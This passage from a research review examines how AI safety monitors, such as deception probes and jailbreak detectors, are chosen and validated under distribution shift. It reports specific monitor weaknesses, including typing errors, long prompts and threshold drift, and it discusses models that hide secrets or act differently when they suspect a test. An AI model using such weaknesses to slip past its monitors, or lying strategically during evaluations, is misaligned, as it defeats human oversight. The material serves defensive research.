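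Cooney and colleagues come closer to the usual selection rule. They used prompted lies to choose the detectors' layers and other settings, measured the detectors on more lies of the same kind, and then tested them on 13 models they had fine-tuned to keep a secret. One of these models assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender.

The median AUROC on prompted lies was 0.93 for the classifier based on unrelated questions, 0.91 for the Apollo-style probe, and 0.87 for a probe that reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" On the fine-tuned models, the medians were 0.62, 0.75 and 0.75, in the same order. Choosing the detector with the highest median on prompted lies would have given a regret of 0.13 and a gain of −0.09.

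The results for individual models do not support this apparent reversal in ranking. On the two base models that Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned, the "Did you lie?" probe had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.905 on prompted lies. The Apollo-style probe averaged 0.895 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.78. After fine-tuning, the medians were 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50 respectively, so the order was the same.

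The pool also included a language model that read the monitored model's written reasoning. It did best on prompted lies and on the fine-tuned models, where its balanced accuracy was 0.82, so a developer who could use it would have had no regret. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favoured this monitor.

Fine-tuning caused only part of the losses. When Cooney and colleagues gave a base model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.90. The other two scored 0.70 or less, so they detected this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning.

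The best evidence that held-out scores can rank deception detectors comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They trained four probe designs on about 153,000 conversations from 28 families, including role-play, deception games and false reports about tool use. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and sometimes also pursues a hidden harmful one. A language model labelled each step by whether it served the hidden task, which largely avoids having to judge what the agent believed.

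On the open model Kimi K3, the two designs that combine information from many tokens and layers had held-out AUROCs of about 0.999, compared with 0.923 for the linear design and 0.917 for a small neural network. On SHADE-Arena, the first two designs scored 0.98, the neural network 0.94 and the linear design 0.89. Choosing by held-out score gave almost no regret and a gain of about 0.03. The two weaker designs ranked in the opposite order on SHADE-Arena, but their held-out figures are averages over single layers, whereas the SHADE-Arena probes combined the layers.

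Held-out scores were less helpful for choosing between the top two detectors. On Qwen3.5-397B, their held-out AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.997, but the one with the lower score caught more harmful steps at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The ranking may have held because the training data was varied. A shortcut that works in one family is unlikely to work in all 28, so the designs probably differed more in how precisely they read the genuine signal than in which shortcuts they used. In the two-signal model, held-out accuracy ranks monitors correctly when they differ in this way.

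### Models that suspect a test

Staged lies may also differ from real ones because the model recognises that it is being tested. Cooney and colleagues worry that a capable model could lie in easily detected ways during a test and save subtler methods for deployment. Held-out accuracy would then rank detectors by how well they catch the easy lies. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has tested this directly for lie detectors.

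A similar problem could arise even if the model has no strategy. If a model treats staged scenarios as fiction, a probe may learn to recognise fiction instead of deception and still do well on held-out examples from the same scenarios. Natarajan and colleagues note that Apollo-style probes often flag innocent stories and role-play as deceptive. Those probes learned from instructions to pretend to be honest or deceptive, not from whole staged scenarios, but their false alarms show that a detector can respond to pretence when nobody is being deceived.

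## What can two monitors with equal held-out scores hide?

Two monitors can tie on held-out data because they have learned different rules that fit it equally well, a problem called underspecification. They can also tie because the score leaves out something that matters later, such as how each monitor behaves at a strict threshold. In experiments, probes that tied for either reason still differed greatly. Held-out scores were still a good guide for some choices, including which layer to use.

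### Probes that tie until the data change

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was right, using a test suite they call ProbeDrift. These probes are not safety monitors, because a wrong answer is neither deception nor misuse. But most of them read the same kind of activations as safety monitors, and a developer would choose among them in the same way.

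ProbeDrift keeps the test questions fixed and moves the training data further away from them. To test a probe on trivia questions, for example, Stacey and colleagues trained it in five ways:

- on other questions from the same trivia dataset
- on a mix of nine other datasets, some of them for summarisation (leave-one-out)
- on a single dataset of medical questions
- on three summarisation datasets
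- on one summarisation dataset

Every training set had 1,800 examples. The score is the prediction-rejection ratio. Suppose we discard answers one at a time, starting with those the probe trusts least, and plot the average correctness of the answers that remain. A good probe discards the wrong answers first, so the average rises quickly and the area under the curve is large. The ratio compares this area with two others:

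ratio = (probe's area − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A probe scores 0 if it does no better than a random order and 1 if its order is perfect. If a random order gives an area of 0.70 and a perfect order gives 0.90, a probe with an area of 0.826 scores 0.63. A negative score means the probe tends to discard right answers before wrong ones.

The table shows figures for the seven Llama-3.1-8B probes that use only supervised training. Each figure is an average over three question-answering datasets whose answers are about two words long.

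| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attention and token probabilities, one-layer network | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attention and token probabilities, two-layer network | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
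| Final-layer activations | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Relative distance from training examples | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Distance from training examples | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |

Three of the seven probes score 0.63 on data like their training data. Under the farthest shift, they score 0.32, 0.08 and −0.36, so a developer who chose among them at random could end up with the best or the worst of the seven.

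These figures come from a single random seed, so some of the spread may be luck. When Stacey and colleagues retrained the final-layer probe with five seeds and tested it on one dataset, its score after training on a different task averaged −0.02, compared with −0.33 for the original seed. Averaging over three datasets reduces this noise, and the gap between 0.32 and −0.36 is probably too wide to be all luck.

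We used the published scores for Llama and Google's Gemma-2-9B to calculate how well the first column predicts the seven probes' ranking after each shift, and the selection gain from picking the top scorer. Three probes tied for the top score on Llama, so we averaged over them.

| Training data | Rank correlation, Llama | Rank correlation, Gemma | Gain, Llama | Gain, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
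| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Several datasets, different task | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The correlations are positive when the training data include the same task and negative when they do not. This fits the idea that held-out scores become less informative as the shift grows, but the evidence from seven probes is weak. A rank correlation among seven items has to reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight correlations does. The evidence is weaker still because six of the seven probes form three closely related pairs, and the two language models share the same datasets.

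The calculation is also limited because Stacey and colleagues retrained each design for every column. A developer who had only summarisation data would score probes on held-out summaries, not on the trivia questions behind the first column. The calculation therefore compares designs, and its negative figures could reflect either no ranking or a reversed one.

A method that needs no training, and uses only the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, did better than all seven under every shift. On Llama it scores 0.57 throughout, because it has no training data to shift away from. A developer choosing by the first column would instead have picked one of the probes that scored 0.63, with a regret of at least 0.25 under the farthest shift. On longer answers, such as summaries, the untrained method was no better than guessing. The trained probes scored up to 0.32 there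 on familiar data and at most 0.12 after any shift, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

The labels may explain part of that failure. When a language model graded the longer medical answers for both training and testing, the middle-layer probe scored 0.69 on familiar data and 0.46 after training on a different task. The same probe, trained on the language model's grades, scored −0.08 on familiar data when Stacey and colleagues tested it with AlignScore, the automatic measure of factual agreement used for their main results. A held-out score can therefore depend as much on the grading method as on what the probe has learned.

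### Layers and tokens

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer has little visible effect on familiar data but a strong effect after a shift. For Llama, a probe at the middle layer scored 0.59 on familiar data and one four layers earlier scored 0.58. When the probes were trained on a different task, they scored 0.30 and 0.18. The 0.01 gap on familiar data is no bigger than the usual variation between seeds, so the earlier layer could easily have scored higher in another run.

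But the held-out scores in the same experiment were a good guide to the best layer. Stacey and colleagues compared eight to ten layers in each of six language models. By our reading of their results, the layer with the best held-out score always scored within 0.03 of the best layer in the leave-one-out test, and within 0.09 after training on a different task. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the held-out scores favoured a layer well past the middle, which scored 0.20 on the different-task test, compared with 0.03 for the middle layer.

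Layers may be easier to rank than whole designs because they differ partly in how clearly they carry the signal, which is the favourable case in the two-signal model. The deception probe that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt is a reason not to rely on this everywhere.

The choice of tokens gave a similar result. Across the six models, a probe that averaged activations over the whole answer scored 0.59 on familiar held-out data, and one that read only the last token scored 0.57. Both scored 0.27 in the leave-one-out test. After training on a different task, the probe with the slightly higher held-out score also did better: the averaging probe scored 0.20 and the last-token probe 0.08.

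For another pair of probes, the held-out score favoured the one that transferred worse. On Llama and Gemma, a probe that read a randomly chosen token of the answer scored 0.42 on familiar data, while one that read the last token scored 0.57. After training on a different task, the random-token probe scored 0.20 and the last-token probe 0.09. Perhaps the last token reflects how answers in a particular dataset tend to end, which helps only on that dataset.

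### What typing errors do to a near-perfect probe

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a much smaller shift than a change of task. They trained probes on 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, then added ordinary typing errors to the test prompts. The simplest probe was linear and used one set of activations from Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message.

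Each message received up to five kinds of typo, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a missing full stop, which changed about three characters on average. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a blog post about the same experiment, gives the example of "passwird" for "password". The typos lowered the linear probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

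Both results are possible because AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a monitor that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Moving the threshold would not recover the loss either. The 85.4% was already measured at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages with typing errors. Catching 96.7% of the malicious messages would mean flagging 5% of the harmless ones. Many malicious messages had dropped to scores that overlap with the highest harmless scores, so no single threshold can separate them.

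David and colleagues traced the problem to the position the probe reads. A wrong letter turned the activations at that token by 43 to 56 degrees, more than the typical angle between the activations of two unrelated prompts at the end of the message. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Many of the added errors were near the end of the message, so they affected a probe that read only the last position. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same position did not help, as the network's detection rate fell by 12.5 points.

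David and colleagues then trained the linear probe on messages with random typing errors. On clean messages, the new version caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and the original caught 97.4%, so ordinary validation would have shown almost no difference between them. On messages with typing errors, the new version caught 93.8% and the original caught 85.4%.

In a third version, the system added a neutral suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, the probe read the activations at the end of the suffix, and the system discarded the suffix before the model replied. This version caught 99.3% of attacks in clean messages and 98.7% in messages with errors. On the left-out datasets that contained both classes, it caught 47.2% of attacks in clean messages, compared with 38.9% for the original. The sturdier probe also had the higher held-out score, by about two points, so choosing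 by that score would have picked it.

### Does the order of designs survive?

David and colleagues also compared five probe designs from a range that Kramár and colleagues developed. One averages activations over the last 16 tokens. Three others read the whole message. The first of these averages over all tokens, the second is an attention probe, and the third, MultiMax, picks out the highest values.

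The first two columns show how many points each design's detection rate fell in cross-validation when messages contained typing errors, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The "scattered" errors put a wrong letter in every second word. The other columns show scores on clean messages from left-out datasets.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Scattered errors | Mean AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy | Detection at 1% |
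|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last position | −12.0 | −6.9 | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% | 38.9% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% | 44.3% |
| Neural network, averaged | −0.3 | −16.8 | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% | 40.6% |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% | 46.3% |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% | 44.3% |

Reading many positions almost removed the loss from typing errors near the end, but it did not protect every design from scattered errors. The averaging network lost least when the errors were near the end and by far the most when they were scattered, because a plain average gives damaged tokens as much weight as intact ones. A developer who tested only errors near the end could have chosen the design most vulnerable to scattered ones.

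On left-out datasets, attention has the best mean AUROC and detection rate, the 16-token probe has the best pooled AUROC, and MultiMax has the best accuracy. Mean AUROC compares prompts only within each dataset, while pooled AUROC also compares them across datasets.

David and colleagues give a separate cross-validated score on clean messages for only the linear probe, so we cannot tell how well clean scores would have ranked the five designs. We can still compare how well each design resisted errors near the end of a message in cross-validation with how well it did on left-out datasets. The last-position probe did worst in cross-validation and on three of the four left-out measures, but the averaging network fell from first to fourth or fifth. Resistance to small errors was therefore only a rough guide to performance on unfamiliar sources.

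The choice of left-out dataset had a larger effect than the choice of design. The last-position probe caught 100% of the attacks in a collection where they were hidden in the output of software tools, and MultiMax caught 6.6%. But the last-position probe also flagged about 93% of the harmless requests in a collection about tool use, while MultiMax flagged 0.1%. The last-position probe may have been reacting to anything that looked like a tool call, which would make its detection rate misleading.

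### Why thresholds drift

A developer usually sets a threshold by scoring harmless examples and choosing the value that only 1% or 5% of them exceed. If the monitor later gives harmless messages higher scores, more of them will exceed the threshold. Suppose the harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every score then rises by 0.5. The false alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6% at one threshold, and from 1% to 3.4% at the other. If attack scores also rise by 0.5, AUROC does not change.

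Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Beyond AUROC* for five jailbreak detectors on four language models. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts that real users had typed. The detector MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that.

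Their figures for Llama-2 show how much similar AUROCs can hide. GradSafe uses gradients, HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal, and perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Detection rates and AUROCs are averages over twelve jailbreak families.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, 5% threshold from real prompts | Detection, 1% threshold from real prompts |
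|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

GradSafe and MTK have almost the same AUROC. With the Dolly threshold, MTK seems much better at catching attacks, but it raises three times as many false alarms on real prompts. When each detector's threshold comes from real prompts instead, GradSafe catches more attacks. At the 1% setting, even perplexity catches more than MTK because some attacks contain very unusual text, although perplexity ranks prompts little better than chance overall.

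A developer who chose the monitor with the highest detection rate at the Dolly threshold would pick MTK. At the 5% threshold from real prompts, however, MTK's detection rate is 13.5 points lower than the linear probe's. On Llama-3, MTK outperformed the linear probe and GradSafe at both thresholds, so drift does not always change the ranking.

Which detector looks better can also depend on the false-alarm rate. On Llama-3, MTK has a higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.962 against 0.938) and catches more attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 1% it catches only 17.4% of attacks, while the linear probe catches 41.6%. On three of the four language models, the detector with the highest AUROC was not the one that caught the most attacks at 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted some detectors to models that the detectors' inventors had not used, so these results are better evidence about the measures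 than about which detector is best.

A tiny drift in its threshold can take a monitor from catching almost all attacks of one kind to catching almost none. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. These attacks shared one underlying request and differed mainly in an added suffix, which may be why their scores were so close together.

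### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Even without a shift, a strict threshold needs many harmless examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a standard result for independent examples. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is no higher than α, a developer needs at least

*m* = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

harmless examples. At 95% confidence this gives 59 examples for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. With the minimum number, the threshold has to equal the highest harmless score, which may be too high to catch many attacks.

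The guarantee also fails if later data come from a different source. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out instructions planted in the text it reads. Each case covered ten attempts at a task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Gao calibrated on 100 cases, enough to support a 10% threshold, but the main probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of the new cases with safe attempts. If the new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

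Counting whole cases matters because a monitor may check an agent many times during a task, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per check, ten independent checks of a harmless task will produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Another of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

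Gao also found a case where a monitor improved even though its AUROC fell. Retraining a refusal-prediction probe to focus on low false-alarm rates cut its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so training for a strict threshold is not a reliable fix.

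Some failures that look like drift can't be fully fixed by adjusting the threshold. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained a probe on each of five language models, choosing the layer and threshold with data from the same sources as the training data. The probes had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test of harmful and harmless requests. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request about the same topic, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing it for an authorised investigation. AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

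At its original threshold, the Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Yet the probes flagged few prompts in XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a developer who ran that test would have had little warning of the problem. When Schwarz refitted the thresholds on other pairs, the probes still misclassified 23% to 33% of requests, because the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlapped so much.

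### When attacks are rare

At a given false-alarm rate, the rarer attacks are in ordinary traffic, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags 9,999 harmless messages. If it catches 97 of the malicious ones, about one alert in 104 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. By Gao's formula, a developer would need almost 30,000 independent harmless examples to support a threshold with that rate.

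Drift makes the queue longer. MTK's false-alarm rates on ToxicChat were 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended 5%. If the false-alarm rate of a threshold set for 1% rose by the same factors, the service would have 23,000 to 54,000 false alarms. A probe that uses little compute can pass its alerts to a language model for a second check. Kramár and colleagues found that such a combination used the language model on less than 10% of cases and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

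A fall in detection is much harder to see in the queue. If typing errors reduced the number of attacks caught from 97 to 85 while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, total alerts would fall from 10,096 to 10,084. The reviewers' workload would barely change, and they would not see the 12 extra attacks that the monitor missed.

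## Would validating on shifted data choose better monitors?

Validating on shifted data can help a developer choose a better monitor if the data weaken the same shortcuts that a later shift will break. Otherwise, it often works no better than validating on ordinary held-out data, and sometimes works worse. In a large comparison of image classifiers, choosing by performance on data sources left out of training did worse than choosing by ordinary held-out accuracy. The closest test on monitors is Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini. Its validation data differed from the training data but contained no long prompts, and some of the probes failed badly on long prompts.

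### Four selection rules

Suppose a developer has labelled prompts from five sources and 100 configurations to choose from, where a configuration fixes a monitor's design and training settings. The developer could choose in any of these ways:

- Pooled validation: apply the usual rule and keep the monitor that scores best on held-out examples from all five sources combined. This works if future data resemble the mix of sources.
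- Leave-one-dataset-out: train each configuration five times, each time without one source, and score it on the missing source. Keep the configuration with the best average and retrain it on all five. This takes 501 training runs, and it works if future sources are like random draws from the population that produced these five.
- A separate shifted set: train on four sources and score every monitor on the fifth. This works if the monitors rank in about the same order on the fifth source as on future data.
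- Oracle selection: score every monitor on labelled data from the test distribution itself. This needs no assumption about the shift, but it needs labels that a developer usually lacks.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz justify pooled validation with a known bound that error on new data is at most the error on the training sources plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ. This gives some reason to prefer the monitor with the lowest error on familiar data. However, the bound only limits how high each monitor's error on new data can be, so that monitor could still do worse than another on new data.

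*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) points out that a more precise validation score does not help if a shift changes which monitor is best.

The two-signal model shows how similar the validation shift has to be to the later one. Take the monitors at 0°, 15° and 33.7°, and suppose the shortcut will eventually change sign. Its strength in the training data is 1.0, but the developer may have validation data in which it is weaker:

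| Shortcut strength in validation data | Score at 0° | Score at 15° | Score at 33.7° | Accuracy of the chosen monitor after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 93.3% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| 0 | 93.3% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% |

Halving the shortcut's strength in the validation data recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the data do not have to contain the flip. But if the validation data differ from the training data in some other way and leave this shortcut at full strength, the developer still picks the monitor at 33.7°.

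Mixing a few shifted examples into an ordinary validation set may not be enough either. If the shortcut is flipped in some of the validation examples and keeps its full strength in the others, the monitor at 0° is chosen only when the flipped examples make up more than 31% of the set. A developer with a small amount of shifted data should therefore score it separately or give it extra weight.

### DomainBed

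Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three of these rules in DomainBed, leaving out the one that uses a separate shifted set. They used nine training methods and seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain for testing, trained each method on the others with 20 random configurations, and used each rule to choose among the 20. They repeated the entire study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

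Oracle selection evaluated each configuration on the test domain only once, at the end of training. This limit prevents researchers from using the test labels to decide when to stop training, but it also means oracle selection can miss a better network from earlier in the run.

The table shows test accuracy under each rule, which we averaged over the nine methods.

| Dataset | Pooled validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Oracle |
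|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 33.7% | 60.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 77.6% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| PACS | 84.6% | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Office-Home | 67.3% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.6% | 45.0% | 52.2% |
| DomainNet | 38.9% | 38.6% | 39.3% |
| Average | 66.6% | 63.0% | 68.9% |

Leave-one-dataset-out validation gave lower average accuracy than pooled validation on every dataset. Across the 63 pairs of method and dataset, it gave higher accuracy in 8, the same in 8 and lower in 47. Colored MNIST accounts for about three quarters of the gap in the overall average, and without it the gap is 1.1 points.

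Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour is a shortcut. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain. Leave-one-dataset-out trains on only one domain at a time, because one of the three is hidden for testing and another is left out.

This probably explains the collapse. When the two remaining domains are the 90% and 10% domains, a network that learns colour from one does terribly on the other, so the rule favours settings that make the network learn almost nothing. When they are the 90% and 80% domains, a network that uses colour does well on both and then fails on the 10% domain. Test accuracies of roughly 50%, 50% and 10% would average 37%, which is close to the observed 33.7%. Pooled validation also fails when the 10% domain is hidden, but in the other two cases the networks it scores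 have trained on both remaining domains and can learn to use shape.

DomainBed is therefore weak evidence about leave-one-dataset-out validation with many sources. A developer with 18 datasets removes only a small part of the training data each time, and the left-out datasets cover more kinds of change. The benchmark may also make pooled validation look better than it is, since many of the benchmark's shortcuts still work in the test domains. DomainBed compares the selection rules with one another, not with a random pick, so it does not measure any rule's selection gain.

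Leaving datasets out is still useful for estimating how much accuracy a chosen monitor will lose on a new source, as Fomin did. A rule can estimate that loss more realistically without ranking the candidates any better.

### What oracle selection gives away

Oracle selection, which uses test labels to choose a network, beat pooled validation by 2.3 points on average in DomainBed, and by 4.6 on Terra Incognita, where the domains are different camera locations. Some sets of candidate networks therefore contained a better network than the one pooled validation selected. But choosing by test labels can also make a training method look better than it would be in use.

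Invariant risk minimisation is a method meant to ignore shortcuts that vary between domains. On Colored MNIST, it reached 70.2% accuracy under oracle selection, against 58.5% for ordinary training. Under pooled validation, the two scored about the same, at 51.8% and 52.0%. The method seems to have produced some good networks, but a developer without test labels would not have known which.

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) found the same thing in time series. In three artificial datasets, a shortcut predicted the label better than the genuine signal during training, then reversed in the test domains. With pooled validation, all nine training methods scored between 9.2% and 10.4% on the test domains, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With oracle selection, the best method reached 63.7% on one of these datasets. Ordinary training reached only 12.1% there, so the models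 it produced included hardly anything better to choose.

The leak is usually much smaller on natural images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy rose when they chose configurations by test accuracy. On four groups of domains, it rose by 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points. The range was lower, at 0.04 to 0.72 points, when one configuration had to serve three test domains at once, because fitting several domains is harder than fitting one. Yu and colleagues also warn of a less visible leak, in which a researcher who knows the test data narrows the range of settings in advance and then follows a strict validation rule within that range.

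Researchers disagree about whether a developer could use oracle selection. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensors, calls it unattainable in real use. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues it is the more realistic rule, since few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from where they will use it.

A developer can come close to oracle selection for a safety monitor's false-alarm rate, but seldom for its detection rate. Once a service is running, the developer can collect plenty of ordinary traffic and measure false alarms on it. Confirmed attacks are rare, and attacks that the monitor missed are hard to find.

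### Validating on a different source

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared validation on pooled data with validation on a separate, shifted set. In one task, a network used the first 48 hours of a patient's intensive-care records to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They trained the network on data from hospitals in three regions of the United States, validated it on hospitals with no recorded region, and tested it on hospitals in a fourth region.

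They then created a shortcut by adding a feature that copied the right answer with some errors. In the most extreme version, the copy was wrong for about 10% of training patients, 50% of validation patients and 90% of test patients. The feature was therefore useless in the validation data and misleading in the test data. The table gives the test AUROC of models trained in the ordinary way under the two rules. The last two rows come from a separate task with chest X-rays from four sources.

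| Data | Pooled validation | Separate shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, copy wrong for 10% in training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| Intensive care, copy wrong for 30% in training | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Intensive care, copy wrong for 50% in training | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Intensive care, no added feature | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| Chest X-rays, eight conditions | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.718 | 0.697 |

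The separate set made a large difference when the shortcut was very strong in training, and almost none when it was weaker. On the unmodified data, it chose slightly worse networks in all three cases, though these differences may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately placed the validation data between the training and test data, and they say the benefit was to be expected. A developer choosing a real validation source would not know whether it differed from the training data in the same way as the data the monitor would face in use.

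Even with the separate set, the AUROC was 0.678, well below the 0.87 of a network that never saw the added feature. The search covered only ten configurations, and perhaps all of them produced networks that used the shortcut.

Developers can get a naturally shifted validation set by using data collected after the training data. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) did this for several tasks. To predict flight delays, for example, they trained on flights from 2016 to 2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024. For comparison, they also tuned the same kinds of model on held-out examples from the training period.

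The choice of validation data mattered more as the training set grew. When neural networks were validated on data from the training period, adding examples beyond about a million kept improving them on familiar data but made them worse on shifted data in several tasks. When they were validated on shifted data, adding examples generally maintained or improved their performance on shifted test data. The choice mattered less for models built from decision trees. A monitor developer with timestamped traffic could do this with little extra work by validating on the most recent labelled conversations, although a new kind of attack may not resemble recent ones.

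Other recent results are less favourable to shifted validation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested whether models could handle new combinations of familiar attributes. Its shifted validation set contained one combination missing from the training data. Selecting models by ordinary held-out accuracy usually worked better than selecting them by accuracy on this set, although it still trailed oracle selection by about 9% on average. One combination may have been too narrow a sample of the new ones.

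The usual rule can also miss the best candidate but choose one that scores almost as well. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reviewed six past searches over training settings. In five of them, the setting with the best held-out score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. In a search on images of polyps, however, the chosen setting was still the best on average over three shifted sets, and in a search on skin images it scored only 0.002 below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting how often a rule misses the best candidate can therefore exaggerate the problem, so regret is the more useful measure.

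### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different data for training, validation and testing. Their harmless training prompts came from one Google product, and their harmless validation and test prompts came from another. None of the harmless validation prompts involved coding, but all of the short harmless test prompts did. The validation set contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts. The test data added jailbreaks, conversations with several turns, and prompts of up to a million tokens.

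Choosing the best of 100 seeds on this validation set lowered the error by a mean of only 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across the ten designs. Most of that gain came from two designs whose seeds varied a great deal, and their errors fell by 0.031 and 0.023. Most of the other eight improved little, and one got worse by 0.003. Choosing each design's best seed on the test data would have lowered the error by a mean of 0.021, so the validation set achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

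The gap in test error between the best design and the simplest linear probe, each with its median seed, was about 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. It was about five times the mean gain, because the two erratic designs raise the mean.

The designs differed most on long prompts, which the validation set did not contain:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
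|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10.0% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

A standard attention probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short attack can be missed among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. MultiMax keeps the highest values from the whole prompt. With 20 of these values, it caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless long prompts. The four designs look fairly similar on short prompts, so those results don't show these differences.

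Kramár and colleagues don't report a validation score for each design, but their results on short test prompts can be used instead. The attention probe missed slightly more short attacks than the rolling attention probe but flagged fewer harmless prompts. It has the lower weighted error because their measure penalises false alarms so heavily. A developer comparing these two designs on short prompts alone would therefore have chosen the attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks.

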